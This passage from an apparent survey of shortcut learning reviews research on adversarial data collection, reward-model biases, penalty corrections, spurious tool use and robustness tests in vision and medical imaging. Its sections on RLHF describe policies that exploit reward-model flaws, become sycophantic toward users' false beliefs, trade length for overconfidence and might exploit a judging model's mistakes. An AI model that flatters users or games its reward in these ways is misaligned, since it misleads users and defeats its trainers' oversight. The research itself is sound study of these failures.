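Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. The first wrote questions to try to fool the language model BERT, the second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups wrote five questions about each of the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay. Workers in the first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong.

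The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. For RoBERTa, the table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over ten training runs:

| Test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial questions written against RoBERTa** | 12.8% | 21.9% |
| **DROP** | 24.4% | 34.1% |
| **SQuAD** | 66.4% | 60.0% |
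| **NewsQA** | 44.0% | 33.8% |
| **SearchQA** | 24.9% | 15.3% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on other adversarial tests, including DROP, for which people also wrote questions meant to fool a model. It usually hurt results on other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones.

Part of the problem came from keeping only the questions that succeeded. When Kaushik and colleagues sampled at random from all the questions the adversarial group wrote, RoBERTa scored 65.4% on SQuAD and 39.5% on NewsQA. Both scores were higher than with only the successful questions, but lower than with ordinary questions.

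The incentive also changed what people asked about. Among 1,130 questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. The questions that fooled BERT also included fewer beginning with "who" (159 compared with 220) and more beginning with "what" (587 compared with 416). BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so the workers had less reason to ask for them. Since the researchers assigned workers to groups at random, the model's presence likely caused these differences.

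This may also explain why reducing a model's reliance on known shortcuts doesn't guarantee better results on other data. Training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance on most of the cues that Mikula and colleagues measured, but adversarial training data can include too few of the ordinary questions a model will face later. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would limit how much the mix of topics changes.

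## Correcting biases in the learned rewards of language models

Reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, give each response a score r. Developers usually train them by fitting the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer the first response. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, its score should be 2.20 points higher, which is also the weight that the optimal classifier gave to a cue that was right 90% of the time. A reward model is in effect a classifier of preferences, and it can learn shortcuts in the same way.

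Length, agreement with the user and a confident tone are common shortcuts to a high score. Each is partly informative about quality, because a longer answer can cover more of the question, agreeing is correct when the user is correct, and people who know an answer tend to state it directly. But annotators may also like these properties when they don't improve the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that some annotators prefer sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, because they find it more supportive, while others share the belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process described here.) The paper also conjectures, but doesn't test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

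Annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs without the reward model giving it a higher average reward, because the reward also depends on how strong the preferences are. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. The reward model then gives corrections a slightly higher reward on average.

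### What optimisation adds

Developers next train the language model, which they call the *policy*, to produce responses that score well. To stop it from changing too much, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage. The best policy for this objective is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. A simpler way to use the scores is *best-of-N* selection, in which the reference policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

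A classifier has no control over its inputs, but a policy writes the responses that the reward model scores. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score well only because of a flaw in the reward model. For agreement with a false belief, Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement always earns one extra point and β is 0.5, the trained policy agrees 76% of the time. If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the figure rises to just 7%. The averages are sensitive to extreme scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

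Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

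They also derived the smallest change to the policy that would stop agreement from rising above its original level. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example above, λ is 1, which exactly cancels the extra point. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this penalty in training. The penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also moves probability from agreeing responses to corrections, which can change other properties of the responses. If corrections tend to be longer, for example, the average response will become longer.

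### Which biases yield to a simple correction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five reward models, four of them among the strongest available and one older model based on DeBERTa. They then tried to remove each bias from the model's internal representation h, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. For length, they compared representations of long and short correct answers to the same maths questions. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction p, and the correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

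h′ = h − (p · h)p

The correction worked fairly well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. The older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. These models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The correction reduced the bias in both directions. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

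Before correction, every model preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the phrase before right answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After correction, each model preferred the direct version when it had identified the right answer and the hedged version when it had not.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the rank correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model had identified the right answer. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half-strength correction left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

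Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. The linear correction couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. This makes sense if the reward model represents agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong in much the same way.

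Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on whether a response resembled the writing of particular language models. They measured this by comparing the probability of each of 4,800 responses under one language model with its probability under nine others. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They class this bias as resistant to linear correction too, mainly on the argument that style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

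### Five possible outcomes

Even when a correction removes a bias from the reward model, it may not improve the policy trained on the new scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse *single-axis mitigations*, which reduce a reward's reliance on one chosen feature. The standard version is a projection:

corrected reward = r − gᵢ · φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the feature, such as length, and gᵢ is its coefficient in a linear regression of the reward on all the features being tracked. With Φ as the list of features, the full set of coefficients is:

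g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

The averages are taken over an *audit distribution*, a fixed set of prompts and responses used to examine the reward model. On this set, the projection sets the chosen feature's coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the correction always passes a test for the targeted bias that uses the same data.

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcome by comparing two trained policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality has changed and whether the average level of any other unwanted feature has changed:

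| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Success with side effects |
| **Quality stays the same** | No effect | Substitution |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Substitution |

"Substitution" has a different meaning here than in the classifier experiments. It includes any change in another bias, even a reduction, but excludes cases where quality improves.

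### Why scores on fixed data can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the audit data can always distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the data.

Their proof uses a reward equal to length + confidence + quality, in which only quality matters. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so correcting for length leaves confidence + quality. Now use this corrected reward to train four different reference policies. The audit data and both rewards are the same each time, so every audit score is the same too. The policies differ only in how length relates to the other features in the responses they write. With β = 1, an adapted version of the example gives these results:

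| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Success with side effects** | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Substitution** | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Overcorrection** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The original reward encouraged long responses. Removing that encouragement lowers quality if a policy's longer responses tend to be better, and makes responses sound more confident if the longer ones tend to be more hedged. The audit data contain neither relationship, so they can't be used to detect either effect.

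The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas the table uses −0.5. With the published value, confidence falls in the case labelled substitution, which most people would call an improvement. Reversing the sign shows that the argument also works when the other bias gets worse.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, not that they usually do. It also assumes that the audit data differ from what the reference policy writes. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

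A second theorem is that measuring the outputs of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from defining the outcomes by changes in those outputs. In practice, identifying the outcome this way requires a good measure of true quality and a complete list of the biases that matter.

Rankings can also fail to reflect changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. Subtracting a feature generally changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can make optimisation stronger or weaker without affecting ranking accuracy.

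### A length penalty that made answers worse

To test for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. The scores came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0 (the control, with no penalty), 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to factual questions, but didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The model's confidence also predicted less accurately whether it was right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

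Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues explain the decline as substitution. The policy could no longer get as much reward from length, so it got more from sounding confident.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Shorter answers may also leave the language model less room to work out a fact. Confidence rose only a little compared with how much accuracy fell, so overcorrection for length could account for much of the damage. Fein and colleagues also list this reward model among those that had already overcorrected for length. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias,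 and the penalty may have created a bias against length where there was little bias in favour of it. Repeating the training with a reward that doesn't depend on expressions of confidence would help separate these explanations.

The length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, although length and sycophancy can be related. Among 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement in some settings.

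Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections using best-of-N selection. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But this figure was calculated across responses to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correction left the four newer reward models favouring shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correction strengthened the same four models' preference for longer responses, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

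The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, did better. In their own tests with 64 responses per prompt, it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Results on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are small, but they are better evidence than a lower correlation on audit data because they come from responses that the corrected reward selected.

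### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish success under their definition. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, although for two of these, those of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, the evidence came from the new tests. Another 12 improved the quality of the policy's outputs, but their developers didn't report the effects on a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 had no measurement of the true quality of the policy's outputs. None of the 30 studies measured the trained policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

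The survey doesn't show how common substitution is, because missing measurements aren't evidence that a method failed. Some of the 12 methods that improved quality may have had no side effects. The standard for success is also strict, because a correction that improved quality and reduced a second bias would count as having side effects. Even a study that met the standard would cover only the biases it measured.

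### Instructions that backfired

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and tell the finished model not to be sycophantic. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya et al., 2026) tested such instructions on 12 models. Each of the 75 test items described a situation and asked the model to choose the better of two replies, one based on sound reasoning and one that flattered or comforted the user. The researchers then classified each model's errors and wrote an instruction aimed at its most common ones. For example, they told a model swayed by emotional language to focus only on logic.

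Accuracy fell for six models, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Three of the 12 had very low scores from the start, mainly because they didn't answer in the required format. Among the other nine, only Mixtral improved, by a single item. Gemma 2 27B fell the most, from 93.3% to 61.3%.

The reported percentages imply that Gemma's errors rose from 5 to 29. Errors from preferring a smoother tone rose from 1 to 15, but hedged agreement, its most common error before the instruction, also rose from 3 to 8. This looks more like a general decline than a swap of one bias for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors due to emotional language were already the most common, and they rose from 5 to 11. DeepSeek Chat's results are closer to a swap, since its one error from hedged agreement disappeared while errors from emotional language rose from 1 to 3, but these numbers are too small to mean much. The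 models also classified their own errors, and their choices between two replies may not show how they would write one.

Pandey and colleagues had more success when they changed the internal activity of another model, Qwen2.5-7B. They added a direction that separated correct choices from incorrect ones, and accuracy on 45 new items rose from 66.7% to a reported 75.8%. Hedged agreement accounted for about 4 of the 15 errors before the change and 7 of the 11 after it, while errors from emotional language fell from 7 to 2. The model plausibly substituted one shortcut for another while improving overall, but the evidence is only a handful of items, and the reported accuracy doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 45.

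### Learning to use a tool for the wrong reason

Rewards that identify the right answer can also teach shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python. The researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then tested the model on maths problems with the same cue.

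The model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the web-index tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. The tag added no information to the question, so the best policy for the training data did not require the tag. The reward did little to discourage needless searches because it depended only on the final answer, and a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

In other runs, the researchers added programming cues to the maths problems, but these cues caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model forms such a shortcut only for a tool that it has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths hardly changed. A stronger test would use a model that did improve at maths. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached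 to factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points.

The researchers also varied how often the cue appeared with factual questions, using an instruction about the format of the answer. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of maths problems:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
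| **100%** | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| **90%** | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| **80%** | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| **70%** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **60%** | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| **50%** | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect seems to disappear between 80% and 70%. However, each row comes from one training run with one cue, so the threshold could easily differ for other cues or longer training.

Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the shortcut by adding a reward for the decision to use a tool. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call cost half a point:

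total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

With this reward, none of the three search-related cues raised the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems stayed about the same or improved. The reward scores whether the tool is needed, which is the core feature for this decision, so it should discourage unnecessary calls whichever cue prompts them, whereas a length penalty targets one particular cue.

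The judge is also a model and can make mistakes, which the policy might learn to exploit with longer training. The published results for this reward cover only maths problems, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. Each run contained only one planted cue, so it is also unknown whether the model would have started using a second one.

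## What evidence a claim of robust generalisation needs

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without specifying which changes the model should withstand. A model may stay accurate when image backgrounds change but lose accuracy when watermarks do. The training data can't show which cues will stay reliable, so someone has to choose the changes, and different tests cover different ones.

Suppose a core cue is right 95% of the time and two shortcuts, A and B, are each right 88% of the time, independently given the label. The best predictor for this data gives the core cue a weight of 2.94 and each shortcut a weight of 1.99, so the core cue outweighs either shortcut alone but not both together. Its accuracy depends heavily on the test:

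| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | 97.5% |
| **New test set where A is right half the time** | 91.5% |
| **Worst group, with groups defined by the label and A** | 83.6% |
| **Flip group where only A misleads** | 95% |
| **Flip group where only B misleads** | 95% |
| **Flip group where both mislead** | 0% |

The in-distribution score applies only to new examples from the same source, and both shortcuts mislead in just 1.4% of those. The new test set adds evidence about one change in A. Worst-group accuracy covers more, because overall accuracy can't fall below it however common each group becomes. But this holds only if the examples within each group stay the same, and B could become less reliable within every group. The flip groups cover any change in the reliability of A and B, as long as everything else stays the same, but they provide no evidence about an unlisted third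 shortcut.

Real networks can have gaps this large. Ordinary training on Alavi's images of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts gave 99.2% accuracy in distribution and 0.0% on the worst flip group.

The number of flip groups doubles with each shortcut, so four shortcuts make 16 groups and eight make 256. Testing them all may not be necessary. In the experiment with four shortcuts, Alavi measured how much flipping each one changed the model's score for an image, then added up the effects. The totals predicted the groups' accuracies almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Counting changed answers instead of measuring the score can miss shortcuts. With eight shortcuts, flipping one rarely changed the answer because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured scores found all eight.

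### Telling reliance apart from difficulty

A lower score on new data is not enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures (2026)*, a paper on fake-speech detectors, separates shortcut failures from ordinary domain shift, such as a change in recording conditions. Such a change can make the task harder for almost any model, including one that uses the right features.

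A better test changes only the suspected cue. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a sound-recognition benchmark, the two test conditions use the same foreground sounds and the same number of classes and examples. Only the pairing of foregrounds with backgrounds differs, so a gap between the scores is good evidence that a model relies on the background.

When editing the cue takes a lot of work, existing data can serve as a first check. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a model predicts the label a cue usually signals more often in texts where the cue is present but that label is wrong than in texts without the cue. Texts with the cue may differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses this check only to decide which cues to test by editing texts.

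Explanations of a model's behaviour need similar checks. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which one feature always matches the label in training, while a second has a correlation of −0.8 with it. In the test data, that correlation is about +0.6. A method that only looks for features that correlate with the model's answers could therefore identify the second feature as a reason for them, even though the model learned the opposite association.

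### Equal scores, different models

Even thorough test results for one model may not apply to another trained the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many predictors from the same data and type of model that do equally well in distribution. An in-distribution test can't distinguish between these predictors, so arbitrary choices determine which one the developer gets.

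The researchers repeated training in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying details such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. The models had similar in-distribution scores but behaved differently on *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not. Some stress tests compare results across subgroups, some use data from a new distribution, and some change individual inputs to check whether the output changes as it should, as in the marker swap on X-rays.

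D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best predictor for the training data must use the shortcut. In those cases, every well-trained model should have much the same flaw. When training is underspecified, an equally accurate model without the flaw may exist, but the developer needs extra information to select it.

Training several models and comparing their stress-test results can help diagnose a failure. Large differences between the models suggest underspecification. Consistent failure is harder to interpret, because gradient descent can favour the same large or simple shortcut every time, even when the core feature would be enough.

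Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found especially large differences between models on the Camelyon tissue slides. Among models with 95% accuracy in distribution, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so random seeds were not the only cause.

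### When better models are better everywhere

Camelyon was an exception. Across most of the datasets they studied, Miller and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line:

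| Training data | New test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| **ImageNet** | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| **FMoW** | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Models usually did worse on the new data, but on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. This is good evidence that improving ordinary accuracy helps with these kinds of changes in the data. It also seems to suggest that shortcuts do little harm, because a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should lose that gain on the new data.

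*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many domain generalisation benchmarks don't test for harmful shortcuts. It derives conditions under which a change in the data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. It also shows that when those conditions hold, benchmarks lose "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation across models between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data.

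The earlier example of a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time illustrates the idea. Suppose different models follow the shortcut on different fractions f of the examples where the cues disagree. If the shortcut is right with probability r in the new data, their accuracies are:

in-distribution accuracy = 90% + 5f points

out-of-distribution accuracy = 90% + (100r − 90)f points

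If r falls only to 0.92, the models that use the shortcut most still do best on both tests, so the plotted points slope upwards. If r falls to 0.50 instead, following the shortcut raises accuracy by five percentage points in distribution but lowers it by 40 on the new data, so the plotted points slope downwards. On a benchmark with the smaller drop, relying on the shortcut still raises the score, so a high score can't support a claim that a model has stopped using it.

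*Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism of FMoW, whose test set doesn't deliberately reverse the correlations in the training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen's team found accuracy on the line in many image datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Such benchmarks are misspecified only as tests of shortcut reliance, and can still be useful for choosing a model to deploy under similar changes.

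The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also turn negative without a reversed shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this, so a negative slope doesn't prove that models rely on a shortcut.

### Failures inside a good average

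A benchmark can also mix examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better with examples on which they do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding the second kind. It records which test examples each of many models gets right, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy. The subset is then tested on models that were not used in the search.

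The correlation across models was 0.86 for all 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital outside the training data, but −0.60 for a selected subset of 55,000. Smaller subsets of other datasets had correlations of −0.3 or lower. These subsets contained about half of the test comments in CivilComments but only 6% of the images in PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

Random subsets kept a positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so choosing hard examples doesn't by itself explain the result. But OODSelect searches for negative correlations, and finding one doesn't identify its cause. Wrong labels in the test set could contribute, since a better model's predictions should match them less often. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices, which makes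 shortcuts plausible but doesn't prove that the models used them.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating accuracy on new data without labels also failed on datasets whose groups involved strong shortcuts. On PACS divided by object category, which creates groups without such shortcuts, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79. Predicted accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for labelled tests when shortcuts are the concern.

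### Corrections that did not transfer between hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a correction made with one hospital's data also worked elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods on four diagnostic tasks. The possible shortcuts were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. They tested the models on five other collections.

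The study's *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups of patients in the rate of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or, when the task is to identify healthy X-rays, calling a sick patient healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. On the Boston data, methods such as group DRO nearly closed some gaps with little loss of overall performance.

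Models' overall performance on the Boston data correlated highly with their performance elsewhere in every case, but their fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the gaps across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation for gaps across groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

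One model that Yang and colleagues trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes on Stanford data. On the Boston data, its rate of calling sick patients healthy was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. Performance worsened for both, but much more for women. A gap can therefore appear at a new hospital even when there was almost none to correct at the original one.

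The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. They compared each choice with the model that was fairest on the outside data, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient characteristic. On average, the model whose internal representation contained the least demographic information came closer to the fairest model than the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Encoding a characteristic is therefore a useful warning sign when developers can't tell from the test data how a model will behave elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model relies on that characteristic.

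Later work suggests that the problem persists in larger medical models. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in groups such as women, younger patients and Black patients. These gaps appeared across five public datasets and were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

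### Will larger models and datasets solve the problem?

The best reason to expect this is that varied data can make a shortcut uninformative even if no one has identified it. In the example with a 90% core cue and a 95% shortcut, suppose a developer adds data from sources where the shortcut is right only half the time. Once the added data makes up more than a ninth of the total, the shortcut is right less than 90% of the time overall, and the best predictor now follows the core cue when the two disagree. The same data could also weaken hundreds of other shortcuts.

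Several earlier results fit this argument. For example, larger vision models lost less accuracy to the ImageNet watermark, and more varied demonstrations made the robot arm rely less on the viewpoint. Synthetic data may also add useful variety, as *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the subsets OODSelect found, without training them on the original datasets. The correlations between accuracy on the original data and on the subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Both sets were out of distribution if the models had not been trained on either, but both may have been in distribution if the public images were in the training data.

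Other evidence is less favourable. When Miller and colleagues compared models pre-trained on ImageNet with models trained from scratch, pre-training changed the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for wildlife photographs but not for CIFAR-10 or FMoW. CLIP still associated watermarks with cartons, and larger language models were not consistently less sensitive to length cues. Varied data help only if the shortcut varies too. A model that can recognise which source an example came from can still use the shortcut for the sources where it works.

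Scale probably removes many shortcuts peculiar to one small dataset, but it is much less clear that it removes those common across the web or in hospital records. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much those models still rely on shortcuts. Developers rarely know everything in a large model's training data, so tests that change one cue in a new input are more informative than another public test set that the model may have been trained on.

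### A certificate based on edited examples

Alavi offers a way to turn such tests into a guarantee. The method applies one or more types of edit, such as replacing a background, and uses an automatic validator to reject edits that seem to change the label. People or another reliable source then check a sample of the accepted edits. With probability at least 1 − α, the following holds for every mixture Q of the original data and the validly edited data:

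error on Q ≤ e + ε₁ + maxₜ [(cₜ + ε₂) / (1 − dₜ)]

Here e is the model's measured error on ordinary labelled examples, and cₜ is the share of its predictions that change after an accepted edit of type t. The bound adds the two because the model can get an edited example wrong only if it got the original wrong or its prediction changed. The bound uses the maximum cₜ so that it covers the most harmful edit type.

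The terms ε₁ and ε₂ allow for sampling error, and shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The last term, dₜ, is an upper limit, calculated from the audit, on the share of accepted edits that changed the label. Dividing by 1 − dₜ allows for the case where none of these bad edits changed the model's prediction, which would make cₜ misleadingly low.

Return to the predictor with shortcuts A and B, and let each edit type replace one shortcut with a random value. The ordinary error is 2.5%, and either type changes 7.9% of predictions. Suppose a tester measures exactly these rates on 5,000 ordinary examples and 5,000 edits of each type, and finds no bad edits in an audit of 100 per type. For a 95% guarantee, the values are:

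| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| **e, ordinary error** | 2.5% |
| **ε₁, allowance for the ordinary sample** | 2.0 points |
| **cₜ, changed predictions** | 7.9% |
| **ε₂, allowance for the edited samples** | 2.2 points |
| **dₜ, limit on bad edits** | 4.7% |

The certified error is 2.5 + 2.0 + (7.9 + 2.2)/0.953 = 15.1%. The true error is 8.5% when one shortcut is random, so the certificate holds but is loose. The bounds in Alavi's experiments also held but were loose. On the cats and dogs, the average bound was 40% and the measured error was 27%. On the watermarked birds, the bounds were 7.8% to 8.9% and the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%.

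However, this predictor is wrong on every example where both shortcuts mislead. The certificate doesn't cover that group, because it allows for mixtures of single edits but not for several edits to the same example. It also doesn't cover examples chosen because one shortcut is reversed, or shortcuts that none of the edits change.

The certificate also depends on the validator accepting valid edits without favouring particular kinds of example. If the validator accepted edits only to images that the model already got wrong, and the edits never changed the model's answers, the model would be wrong on all the edited data while the certificate stayed low. Finally, the tester needs an audit without mistakes and data that played no part in choosing the model or the edits. Alavi used known image components or other AI models for the audits, with no human checks, so an audit without mistakes may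 be hard to achieve for generated edits.

### What a careful report would contain

The report should begin with a claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "accuracy stays above 90% for every combination of these backgrounds and watermarks, on photographs from these three sources". It should define the task and the core feature, list the suspected shortcuts, and explain how the researchers looked for them. The evidence should then include:

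- In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on every flip group, before and after any correction. If there are too many groups, the report should explain how the researchers chose which to test.
- The number of examples in each group and the uncertainty in each score. Two correct answers out of two are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 16%, at 95% confidence. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores based on such tiny groups overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong training settings.
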